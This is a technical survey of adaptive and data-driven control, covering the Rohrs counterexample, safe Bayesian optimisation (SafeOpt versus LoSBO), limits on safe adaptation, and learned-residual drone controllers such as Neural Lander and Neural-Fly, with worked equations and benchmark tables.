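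The 80 per cent loss was an assumption chosen to represent the electrical disturbance. The timeline, however, shows an intermittent fault that stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulation therefore shows that one set of conditions could have produced much of the accident, but it cannot establish that those conditions occurred. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data to examine the electrical, control and instrument failures together.

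With a redesigned controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault and completed its manoeuvre. Dydek and colleagues concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the new controller was designed to allow for lost effectiveness and for known limits on how far the control surfaces can move, so the simulated fault was inside its uncertainty set. The actuator model in the 2008 paper also limits how far the surfaces can move but not how fast, although the real surfaces were moving at their maximum speed during the final oscillation.

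### A proof of stability without known parameters

The MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proofs for a related method, model-reference adaptive control. Here too a reference model describes the desired response, but a formula derived from a stability argument updates the gains. Suppose the plant obeys

dy/dt = −a·y + b·u,

where y is its output and u its input. The designer knows that b is positive but knows neither number. The output should follow a reference model with the response

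dy_M/dt = −3·y_M + 3·r,

where r is the command. The controller is u = k_r·r + k_y·y. If k_r were 3/b and k_y were (a − 3)/b, the plant would behave exactly like the model, but the designer cannot calculate these ideal gains. The controller instead measures the error e = y − y_M and updates its gains by

dk_r/dt = −r·e and dk_y/dt = −y·e.

If the output is too high while the command is positive, for example, k_r falls. To prove that this is stable, define a quantity V that combines the tracking error with the distance of the gains from their ideal values:

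V = ½·e² + (b/2)·[(k_r − 3/b)² + (k_y − (a − 3)/b)²].

Differentiating V and substituting the equations above makes every term containing an unknown gain error cancel, leaving

dV/dt = −3·e².

V can never increase, so the error and the gains stay bounded, and for any bounded command the error tends to zero. The gains need not reach their ideal values. This looks like a big advantage over a fixed gain, because the proof needs no range for a or b, whereas a fixed gain in the earlier one-number example could not cover a range of a wider than 2.

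This requires assumptions about the plant's structure. The plant must have exactly the stated form, with constant parameters and no disturbance. For more complicated plants, the designer must know an upper limit on the number of modes. The designer must also know the relative degree, which determines how quickly the plant's response weakens as the input's frequency rises. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists similar requirements for controllers that work in time steps: a known delay, limits on the model's complexity and a known sign for the input's effect.

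### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the structure is slightly wrong. Their designer assumes a plant with a = 1 and b = 2, so the ideal gains are k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1. In the real plant, the input first passes through an extra lag. The plant receives v in place of u, where

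d²v/dt² + 30·dv/dt + 229·v = 229·u.

With no input, the two fast modes in this equation decay 15 times as quickly as the mode the designer modelled. Slow inputs pass through them almost unchanged, so leaving out their lag seems reasonable. For the assumed plant, any fixed k_y below 0.5 gives a stable loop, however strong the feedback, but for the real plant k_y must also stay above about −17. At that limit the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. The plant delays a sine wave of that frequency by half a cycle, so the feedback reinforces the oscillation instead of opposing it.

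Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, well inside the stable range, and tried several inputs. A disturbance here is an unwanted signal added to the measured output.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Gains grow, then the loop becomes unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
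| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle while k_y drifts, then the loop becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Same slow drift, then instability |

The drift in the fourth test follows from the update formula. The disturbance appears both in the measured output and in the error, so their product contains its square. A square is never negative, and its average keeps pushing k_y downwards. The constant command offers little resistance, because the average output matches it whenever k_r + k_y = ½. The two gains can slide along this line without any visible loss of accuracy. If A is the amplitude of the oscillation in the measured output, averaging over a cycle gives

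dk_y/dt ≈ −A²/4.

At this rate k_y takes roughly 590 seconds to go from −0.65 to −17. That agrees well with the simulation, in which the instability begins after about 560 seconds. Until shortly before then, an engineer watching the output would have seen a small, steady oscillation and no sign of trouble. A weaker disturbance only delays the failure. If the disturbance were a tenth as large, the drift would take 100 times as long, about 16 hours.

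In the first test, the loop failed while the gains were still in a range that would be stable if they were fixed. A command at 16.1 radians per second creates an error at the same frequency, and the adaptation keeps amplifying it. It is therefore not enough to check that every gain the controller might choose is safe when fixed.

### Four repairs and the bounds they need

Researchers responded by changing the update formula or the commands. Each change requires some of the prior knowledge that adaptation had seemed to make unnecessary.

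| Repair | How it works | What the designer must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Adaptation stops while the error is small | The largest error that disturbances alone can cause |
| Leakage | The gains continually decay towards zero or a prior guess | A decay rate strong enough for the worst disturbance, and the guess |
| Projection | The gains must stay inside a fixed set | A set that contains good gains and excludes dangerous ones |
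| Persistent excitation | The command keeps varying, so that the data determine all the gains | The frequencies at which the model is accurate, and the size of the disturbances |

In the fourth test, a dead zone would have to be wider than the disturbance to stop the drift. The disturbance has an amplitude of 0.5, but feedback amplifies it to 0.55 at the initial gains and to 0.75 when k_y is near −4. A much wider dead zone would stop the drift, but the controller would then ignore genuine errors of the same size.

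Leakage adds a term −σ·k to the rate of change of each gain k, where σ is a small positive number. This limits the drift, but it also acts when there is no disturbance. Under a long, constant command in the Rohrs example, both gains would settle near ¼. The output would still match the command, but the plant would take six times as long as the reference model to respond to a new command. Leakage towards a prior guess of the gains avoids most of this if the guess is good.

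Projection limits the drift most directly, by keeping the adapted gains within a chosen set. Keeping k_y between −5 and 0, for example, would stop the drift well short of the stability limit at −17. But the designer could not find that limit from the assumed first-order plant, which stays stable under any stronger feedback. Choosing the set requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model left out. The MH-96 also had a maximum gain, but a maximum suited to thin air was far above the critical gain at lower altitudes.

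### Would a competent designer have avoided the failure?

Karl Johan Åström's commentary, printed with the 1985 paper, attributed the failures to poor excitation. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one gain, but the controller was adjusting two. Åström recommended a command that varies slowly enough for the model to be accurate and strongly enough to outweigh the disturbances. If the designer cannot choose the command, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting when the data are uninformative. Practical adaptive systems already used such schemes, which Åström summed up in the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

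This is a good answer to the first test. It is odd to give a large command at 16.1 radians per second to a plant whose reference model responds at a rate of 3, and designers can filter such commands out. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that limiting the command would solve that problem.

The tests with constant commands are much harder to dismiss, because an autopilot holding an altitude has a constant command and small periodic disturbances such as electrical hum are common. Supplying enough excitation can also require more movement than is possible for a machine that is supposed to hold still. When adaptation is slow, the gains can settle under a sine-wave command only if its amplitude is at least four times that of the disturbance in the measurement. That ratio applies at the most favourable frequency, 3 radians per second, and it rises to nearly seven at 1 radian per second.

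So a competent designer could have prevented every failure in the table, but only with knowledge that the stability proofs did not require, and nothing in the proofs showed that it was missing. The 1983 version of Rohrs and colleagues' paper concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The milder 1985 version accepted them where engineers could guarantee stability in some other way, such as by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

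Later work proved guarantees for some of the repairs. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that with projection every signal stays bounded, for any command and for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. They noted that most earlier answers had been qualitative or had held only near a particular operating condition. Their result counters the claim that adaptation must eventually fail on such plants. But a bounded signal can still be large, and an aircraft needs bounds tight enough to keep loads below what its structure can withstand.

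More general guarantees can be too weak to use. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) describes a 1988 solution that covers a broad class of linear plants. The solution's bounds worsen so quickly as parameter uncertainty grows that it guarantees only negligible robustness.

The same difficulty affects adaptive controllers that use neural networks. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the part of the plant that the model misses, η, satisfies

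|η| ≤ δ·(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖),

where Y and U are vectors of outputs and inputs and δ must not exceed a threshold δ₀. A larger network may fit the plant better and so reduce η. It can also react more sharply to small changes in its inputs, which lowers δ₀. Engineers who use a larger network therefore cannot assume that the theorem covers their system more easily. They must still show, from some other source of knowledge, that the remaining error is below the threshold.

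## Tuning a controller safely from data

Engineers can try to get such a bound from data and then design a single controller that works for every machine the bound allows. The experiments that supply the data may also be dangerous, so in many applications every trial has to be safe, even while the engineers know little about the machine.

### Estimate, bound, design

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, worked out the whole procedure for plants of the form

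x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t).

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers that sensors measure in full; u is a list of p inputs; and w is a random disturbance. The unknown matrices A and B replace the single unknown number in the earlier example. Engineers start the plant at zero, feed it random inputs for a few steps, reset it, and repeat this N times. They then estimate A and B by the same method as in that example.

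Next comes the bound. Suppose the inputs and disturbances are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations σ_u and σ_w. Once N exceeds 8(n + p) + 16·log(4/δ), the error in B is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

16·(σ_w/σ_u)·√((n + 2p)·log(36/δ)/N).

The bound for A has the same form, but with σ_u replaced by a measure of how strongly the inputs and disturbances move the least responsive part of the plant. Both errors fall as 1/√N, as in the one-number example.

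The constants in the error bound are large. Dean and colleagues tested the method on a slightly unstable simulated plant with three states and three inputs, and σ_u equal to σ_w. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula bounds the error in B by 123/√N, where N is the number of runs. The true B has size 1, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about 1.5 million runs. One reason the bound is so large is that the proof uses only the last step of each run, because measurements within a run depend on one another.

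For practical use, Dean and colleagues suggest the bootstrap. The engineers treat the estimated model as the truth, simulate 2,000 new sets of experiments from it, and re-estimate the matrices each time. Their bound is the error that 95 per cent of the re-estimates stay within. In the tests this was about twice the true error, which is close enough to design with. But the bound is approximate, and for mission-critical systems Dean and colleagues suggest the proven bounds.

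The last step is to find a controller with a low cost for the worst plant within the bounds. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they solve a cautious approximation. Its main constraint resembles the small-gain condition: the size of the model errors, multiplied by the closed loop's response to disturbances, must stay below 1. A controller that meets the constraint stabilises the true plant if the error bounds hold. With enough data, its excess cost also falls at least as fast as 1/√N. (This is for a fully measured state. With partial measurements, the lower bound that Lee and colleagues proved can make the need for data far greater.)

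The test plant shows why the error bound is useful. Its cost function penalises inputs a thousand times as heavily as deviations, so the optimal controller removes only 3 or 4 per cent of a deviation at each step. A small error in the model can then make the loop unstable. After 60 runs, a controller designed as if the estimates were exact stabilised the true plant in about 80 of 100 repetitions. In the other 20 or so, the engineer would have had no warning of the failure. The robust method reports that it cannot find a controller when the uncertainty is too large. However, the ordinary controller often performed better than the robust one when it worked.

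The design step uses only the size of the model error, so its guarantee holds even if the error is nonlinear or changes from one moment to the next, as long as it stays within the bound. The statistical step applies much more narrowly because, like the one-number estimate, it assumes a linear, constant plant and independent disturbances.

This procedure does not make the experiments themselves safe. The engineers feed random inputs to a plant that may be unstable, and rely on being able to reset it.

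### Testing only settings that look safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation addresses the danger of testing new controller settings. An engineer has a working controller and wants to find better settings, such as its gains. Let f(x) be the performance with setting x. Each trial returns f(x) plus noise, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The engineer must supply at least one safe setting to start from. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Researchers have since used it or its variants to tune robots, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation.

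SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown values of f at any list of settings as a draw from a joint bell curve. A common choice of kernel, the rule for how values at different settings relate, is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. Settings much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same performance, and the performance at one setting carries almost no information about settings several ℓ away. After t trials the process gives a prediction μ_t(x) and a standard deviation σ_t(x), which is small near the tested settings.

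The standard deviation describes a function drawn at random, but the machine has one fixed f. To cover it at every setting and after every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm needs a wider band:

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t·σ_t(x), with β_t = ‖f‖ + R·√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

R bounds the strength of the noise, and γ measures how much the earlier trials could have revealed about f. The norm ‖f‖ is large if f takes large values or changes quickly compared with the kernel's length scale.

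SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant L, the most that performance can change per unit of distance between settings. It allows a trial at x′ if some setting x that it already counts as safe satisfies

μ_t(x) − β_t·σ_t(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.

The method tries the setting with the widest band among the allowed settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. A version popular in robotics leaves out L and requires only that the bottom of the band at x′ be at least h.

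The norm has a direct effect on how bold the search is. Suppose the threshold is 0, a first trial without noise returns 2, and the engineer assumes that the norm is at most B. The version without L then allows trials up to a distance of

ℓ·√(ln(1 + 4/B²))

from the first setting. That is 0.70ℓ for B = 2.5 and 0.20ℓ for B = 10. An engineer who assumes 2.5 when the truth is 10 lets the next trial go three and a half times too far.

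### The norm that engineers have to guess

Data cannot give an upper limit on the norm. As *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains, the standard curve through a set of exact measurements has the smallest norm of all functions that fit them, so its norm is only a lower limit on the true one. The real f could have a narrow dip between two tested settings, which can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing any measurement.

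In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical upper limit on it. They also found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced β_t with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, so the published safety proofs don't apply to those implementations.

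To see whether this matters, they generated 100 artificial functions of one setting, each with a norm of exactly 10, and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The versions that calculate β_t from a norm were allowed a 1 per cent probability of failure. In the table, performance is 0 at the safety threshold and 100 per cent at the best possible value. The last row shows LoSBO, their own alternative.

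| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs in which the search never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed as 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed as 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
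| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

When the norm is guessed as 2.5, the average failure rate is below the guaranteed limit of 1 per cent. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and an engineer has only one machine, which may behave like the worst function. A high guess is safe but often useless. With a guess of 20, the search failed to start in more than two thirds of the runs, and even with the correct norm it failed to start in almost a third.

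These simulations use simple functions, so they cannot show how often tuning goes wrong on real hardware, where researchers have reported successes with fixed values of β. The simulations also favored SafeOpt in one respect, by giving it the right kernel and a nearly exact Lipschitz constant. When Fiedler and colleagues gave it too long a length scale, unsafe trials occurred even with the correct norm. Engineers also cannot find a good β by trial and error if every failed trial causes an accident.

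### A limit on the slope instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. Let E be the largest possible noise. If a trial at x returned y, the algorithm may try x′ when

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.

Noise can have raised y by at most E, and performance can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so f(x′) is at least the left-hand side. This guarantee is deterministic. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe settings to try, but its errors only make the search less efficient, so engineers can set β freely.

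LoSBO had no unsafe trials in the experiments because it had the right L, which Fiedler and colleagues calculated from the known functions and increased by 10 per cent. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest taking L for a real machine from physics or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge whether the result is reliable. LoSBO also needs the noise to have a hard limit, which Gaussian noise does not have. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that the search eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach.

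*PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keep the norm and try to estimate it from the trial data. The 2025 paper includes a safety proof for its algorithm, and argues that a Lipschitz constant L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. That is a fair point if both have to come from data, but Fiedler and colleagues had already ruled out estimating L during tuning, because the trials needed for the estimate must themselves be safe. They favor L because an engineer can understand it as a sensitivity and compare it with what is known about the machine, whereas nobody has a comparable intuition for the norm.

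Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, address the noise assumption by deriving a high-probability limit on the noise that also covers distributions with frequent extreme values. They used it to tune a simulated robot arm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proposes a different kind of band. Its algorithm tuned a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a rotating arm, without a safety violation. This is encouraging, but an experiment on one laboratory device cannot test a claim about rare failures.

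*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a September 2026 review, still lists a safe starting point, a known or estimated norm limit and the correct kernel as requirements of SafeOpt's guarantees. It adds that finding a Lipschitz constant is "not trivial" either, though engineers have used the Lipschitz method to tune a car's steering control.

### When safe trials reveal too little

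A search may stall because its algorithm is too cautious, but *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) proves that on some machines every safe controller gets stuck, however good its statistical methods.

His simplest example is a machine that can overheat. In each of T rounds the controller picks a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. The machine starts with thermal headroom d0, and each command uses up θ·u² of it. Running out counts as a safety violation. A healthy machine has θ = 0 and never heats up, while a worn one has θ = 1. After each command the controller receives only the reading θ·u plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. It doesn't measure the headroom.

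The controller must be safe on both machines. Until it has good evidence that the machine is healthy, it has to keep the sum of all its u² within d0/θ, the budget of a worn machine. The readings are its only evidence, and a command u yields

θ²·u²/(2σ²)

nats. (A nat is a unit of evidence. One nat multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 2.7, in the sense of a geometric average.) Evidence and heat are both proportional to u², so the controller gains nothing by splitting its budget into many small commands or spending it on a few large ones. The total evidence it can gather before leaving the budget is at most

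(θ²/(2σ²))·(d0/θ) = θ·d0/(2σ²).

With θ = 1, d0 = 2 and σ = 1, this is 1 nat. The first command to exceed the budget would provide more evidence, but only after the controller has taken the risk.

Suppose T is 1,000 and the permitted probability of a violation is 1/T², or one in a million. The controller then needs roughly 2·log T = 13.8 nats before it can leave the budget with confidence, but it can never have more than 1. A longer run increases the shortfall, because the requirement grows with T while the limit stays at 1 nat.

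Saligrama converts this into a loss. A controller designed for the healthy machine uses full commands and earns 1,000. One that stays within the worn machine's budget does best by spreading it evenly, and earns √(2·1,000), or about 45. On a healthy machine, any controller that is safe on both must forgo at least a fraction

½·e^(−1) ≈ 18 per cent

of the difference of 955, less small corrections for the permitted violations. That is a loss of about 176, and the corrections come to about 0.002.

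The 18 per cent is a simplified bound, and the real loss is much larger. The exact inequality in Saligrama's theorem gives about 90 per cent for these numbers. The probability of leaving the budget must be one in a million on a worn machine, and 1 nat of evidence can raise it to at most about one in ten on a healthy machine.

The obstacle also arises beyond this toy machine. Saligrama proves a similar result for a linear plant with a quadratic cost. In that setting, the controller measures the regulated state perfectly, but it is unknown which of two inputs is using up a hidden safety margin.

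### Experiments that are safe to repeat

Changing the overheating machine or its sensors can give the controller enough evidence, but better statistics cannot. If the machine recovers 0.1 units of headroom in every round, the evidence available after t rounds rises to 1 + 0.05·t nats, and the controller has the 13.8 nats it needs after about 256 rounds. A sensor that measures the remaining headroom works even if the machine never recovers any. After one full command, a worn machine has one unit less headroom than a healthy one, and the difference remains. Each later reading adds half a nat without heating the machine, so fewer than 30 readings are enough.

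In the most favourable case, taking the safe action also measures the unknown parameter. Saligrama's example is a vehicle that repeatedly drives towards a wall from a distance of 1 and brakes as hard as it can. Its braking strength θ is constant and lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The vehicle stops from speed v within a distance of v²/(2θ), so its highest safe speed is √(2θ). Each stop provides a noisy measurement of θ, and the vehicle then returns to the start. The runs don't use up any resource, so the evidence about θ grows with each one.

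The controller still has to use its measurements carefully. If it sets its speed from their plain average, it is as likely to overestimate θ as to underestimate it, so each run has a 50 per cent chance of hitting the wall. More data make the overshoot smaller but no less likely. By the tenth run, the probability of at least one collision is about 81 per cent.

Saligrama's controller sets its speed using the lower end of a confidence interval for θ that is valid for all runs at once. It starts at the speed that is safe for θ = 0.5 and goes faster as the interval narrows. Its total loss over T runs, compared with a controller that is given the true θ, grows only as √(T·log T), so the average loss per run tends to zero. It never hit the wall in 20,000 simulated sequences of 5,000 runs each, and the probability of a collision anywhere in a sequence is provably below one in 25 million.

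The safety margin becomes cheap quite quickly. With the simulated noise of 0.3, keeping the risk of a single run at 1 per cent after 100 stops requires lowering the estimate of θ by 0.07. If θ is 1, that typically costs about 3.5 per cent of the speed. (Covering every run at once takes a wider margin.)

The speed of the first run depends entirely on the designer's range (θ is at least 0.5), as did the provisional gain in the one-number example. The later runs also depend on the brakes staying the same.

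## Drones flown with a physical model and a learned correction

Small drones are harder to model than the braking vehicle, for which engineers trusted the equation and lacked only one number. Designers know Newton's laws, the drone's mass and its rotors, but they have no good formula for the force of the air on the drone near the ground or in a strong wind. In two experiments at the California Institute of Technology, researchers kept the known equations and trained a neural network to predict this force. They also proved that the controllers were stable, under assumptions about how wrong the network could be.

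### From white models to black ones

*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019), a guide to building models from data, ranks models by colour, with lighter shades for those that rely more on physics. A snow-white model consists of physical equations with known constants. If engineers have to fit some of the constants to data, the model is off-white. In darker grey models, physical reasoning only guides the choice of variables. For example, engineers at a Swedish pulp factory wanted to know how long pulp stays in a buffer vessel. A linear model fitted to the raw measurements reproduced 21 per cent of the variation in the output. But pulp passes through faster when the flow is high or the vessel is nearly empty. After the engineers rescaled time to allow for this, a linear model reproduced 60 per cent.

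Black-box models use flexible functions with no physics in them. Schoukens and Ljung warn that such models mostly reflect the data used to fit them, and engineers should not use them outside the range of those data unless physical insight indicates how the function continues.

The drone controllers add a learned residual to a known physical model, giving the sum f_n + f_l from the start of the report. *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning* (2025) defines the true residual as the real function minus the physical model's prediction. The network only has to learn this residual, which is often smaller and simpler than the whole function.

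### Neural Lander

A drone that hovers close to the ground gets extra lift from the air its rotors push against the surface. This ground effect makes precise landings difficult, and the existing formulas for it assume a steady flow of air. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, kept the equation

m·dv/dt = m·g + F + f_a,

where m is the drone's mass, v its velocity, g gravity, F the force from the rotors and f_a the unknown force from the air. They measured the mass and the rotors' thrust on the ground. A pilot then flew the drone for about six minutes, at heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres. Subtracting gravity and thrust from mass times acceleration gave f_a at each moment. A network with four hidden layers learned to predict it from the drone's height, velocity, attitude and motor commands. In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted force from the force it requests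 from the rotors.

A network can fit its data well and still have an output that changes abruptly between data points. Shi and colleagues prevented this by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the same kind of slope limit that LoSBO uses. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, and each hidden layer then replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most its largest singular value, σ(W), and replacing negative numbers with zero never increases the distance. The Lipschitz constant of the network is therefore at most the product of σ(W) over all layers.

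Spectral normalisation rescales every matrix during training, so that

W becomes W·γ^(1/n)/σ(W),

where n is the number of matrices and γ is the limit the designer has chosen. Each matrix then stretches distances by at most γ^(1/n), and all n together by at most γ. With five matrices and a limit of 32, for example, each may stretch distances by a factor of 2.

The proof of stability uses this limit twice. The first use concerns a circular calculation. The force from the air depends on the motor commands, which the controller has yet to choose. The controller therefore predicts the force from its previous command, calculates a new command, and repeats. If L_a is the network's Lipschitz constant and B is the matrix that converts commands into thrust and torque, an error in the command shrinks with every repetition as long as

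σ(B⁻¹)·L_a < 1.

The second use concerns the drone's motion. Let s be the velocity error plus Λ times the position error, and let K be the feedback gain that acts on s. (In three dimensions K and Λ are matrices, and their smallest eigenvalues matter.) In flight the controller repeats the calculation only once per time step, so its prediction relies on a slightly old command. Shi and colleagues assume that the command changes by at most ρ·|s| from one step to the next. The old command then adds at most L_a·ρ·|s| to the force error. If the network's own error never exceeds ε, the quantity V = ½·m·|s|² satisfies

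dV/dt ≤ −(K − L_a·ρ)·|s|² + ε·|s|.

V therefore falls whenever |s| is greater than ε/(K − L_a·ρ), and the position error eventually shrinks to at most

ε / (Λ·(K − L_a·ρ)).

A steeper network makes this limit larger, and the guarantee disappears if L_a·ρ reaches K.

The weak point is ε, which Shi and colleagues assume rather than calculate. Spectral normalisation limits how fast the network's prediction can change, but the real force may change faster. Suppose the network's error at some data point is e and the real force has Lipschitz constant L_f. At a distance r from that point, the error can be as large as

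e + (L_a + L_f)·r.

Someone has to supply L_f from knowledge of the air, just as an engineer using LoSBO has to supply a slope limit for the machine. The paper's conclusion that the analysis "implies generalization to unseen domains" is too strong, because the theorem assumes that the error in those domains is bounded.

The assumption about ρ is also informal. The supporting argument shows that changes in the command become small, but the theorem requires them to go to zero as s does. This gap is easier to repair, because if the changes stay below a constant c, the error limit becomes (ε + L_a·c)/(Λ·K), which is larger but still finite.

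In repeated take-offs and landings, the same controller without the network ended with a height error of 0.13 metres because the drone floated on the cushion of air beneath it. Adding the network reduced the height error to zero and sideways drift by up to 90 per cent. A linear correction in place of the network reduced the height error, but not enough for the drone to land. When Shi and colleagues trained the network without spectral normalisation, the controller could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash.

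They also flew the drone along an ellipse that passed partly over a table, where the ground effect changes sharply at the edge. For this test they trained a new network on flights near the table and gave it the drone's horizontal position as an extra input, so it learned the effect of one table in one place. The network reduced the height error from 0.153 to 0.027 metres.

### Neural-Fly

Wind cannot be learned in this way, because the same drone at the same speed experiences a different force in every wind. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the unknown force into two factors:

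f ≈ φ(q, dq/dt)·a(w).

The network φ takes the drone's position, attitude and velocities as inputs and is the same in every wind w. The vector a contains 12 coefficients that depend on the wind. The network is trained before the flight and then stays fixed, while the controller adjusts the coefficients during the flight.

The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two in each of six constant winds from still air to 6.1 metres per second. This gave 36,000 data points, and training took five minutes on a desktop computer. In each training step, the algorithm draws two separate batches of data from one of the winds. It fits coefficients to the first batch by least squares, then adjusts the network so that those coefficients also predict the forces in the second.

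With this procedure, the network could memorise the forces in each of the six winds and then fail in a seventh. It could identify each wind from the drone's pitch, because a drone leans further into a stronger wind. O'Connell and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the wind from the first network's output, and penalised the first network when those predictions were accurate. This pushes information about the wind out of φ and into the coefficients.

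In flight, the controller estimates the missing force y from the measured acceleration and updates its coefficients â by

dâ/dt = −λ·â − P·φᵀ·R⁻¹·(φ·â − y) + P·φᵀ·s.

The second term corrects errors in the predicted force, and the third corrects errors in the drone's path. P and R are matrices that set the speed of adaptation. The first term is leakage, one of the four repairs for the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found. It allows the proof to work without persistent excitation, so the drone does not have to make extra movements to keep all 12 coefficients identifiable. The theorem says that the position error converges to at most the largest value over time of

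C₁·|d| + C₂·|ε| + C₃·(λ·|a| + |da/dt|).

Here d is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, ε is now measurement noise, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the controller and the network. Leakage adds the term λ·|a|, which remains even if the network is perfect and the wind is constant. Rapidly changing wind increases |da/dt|.

O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6-kilogram drone around a 2.5-metre-wide figure of eight, taking 6.28 seconds per lap. The table gives its mean position error in centimetres over six laps. The first of the three comparison controllers slowly corrects accumulated error. The other two, L1 adaptive control and incremental nonlinear dynamics inversion (INDI), quickly estimate the missing force from recent measurements, without learning how it depends on the drone's motion.

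| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear with slow correction | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly with a constant in place of the network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with a network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
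| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Only the first two winds are within the training range. Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every test, though its error tripled between still air and the strongest wind, which was twice as fast as any in training. Its error was about 30 per cent lower than the best comparison controller's within the training range, 35 per cent lower at 8.5 metres per second, and 14 per cent lower at 12.1. The network trained on a smaller drone also beat all three comparison controllers, so it had learned much that was not specific to one machine.

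The drone also flew through gates with a clearance of about 10 centimetres. The wind in those flights never exceeded 4.9 metres per second, well within the training range. At 12.1 metres per second, a mean error of 8.7 centimetres would have left almost no room. The theorem cannot show whether the drone would fit, because applying it requires a limit on d in that wind, and the training flights provide no data on wind that fast. The direct evidence at each wind speed in the table is about 38 seconds of flight.

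### Comparisons on public benchmarks

Drone experiments compare whole controllers. Researchers compare the models alone by fitting them to one part of a shared set of recordings and testing them on another. Two such sets are Silverbox, recorded from an electronic circuit that behaves like a mass on a spring whose force includes a cubic term, and Cascaded Tanks, recorded from two water tanks, one draining into the other, with a pump that sometimes makes them overflow. The table gives root-mean-square errors on the test data. The Silverbox errors come from *State-Space Kolmogorov Arnold Networks for Interpretable Nonlinear System Identification* (2025), and the Cascaded Tanks errors come from *Non-intrusive nonlinear reduced-order modeling with variable projection* (2026).

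| Benchmark | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Silverbox | Linear, black-box | 0.0135 V |
| Silverbox | Network with interpretable structure, grey-box | 0.0039 V |
| Silverbox | Deep encoder network, black-box | 0.0014 V |
| Silverbox | Polynomial, black-box | 0.0003 V |
| Cascaded Tanks | Polynomial, black-box | 0.45 |
| Cascaded Tanks | State-space network, grey-box | 0.221 |
| Cascaded Tanks | Physical model of the overflow, grey-box | 0.18 |

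Physics helps with the tanks, where the recordings are short and the overflow is abrupt. On Silverbox, however, the grey-box model's error is 13 times that of the black-box polynomial. Calling the polynomial "black-box" is a little misleading. A polynomial of degree three can represent a cubic spring exactly, so whoever chose it supplied the right structure, whether or not they knew the physics.

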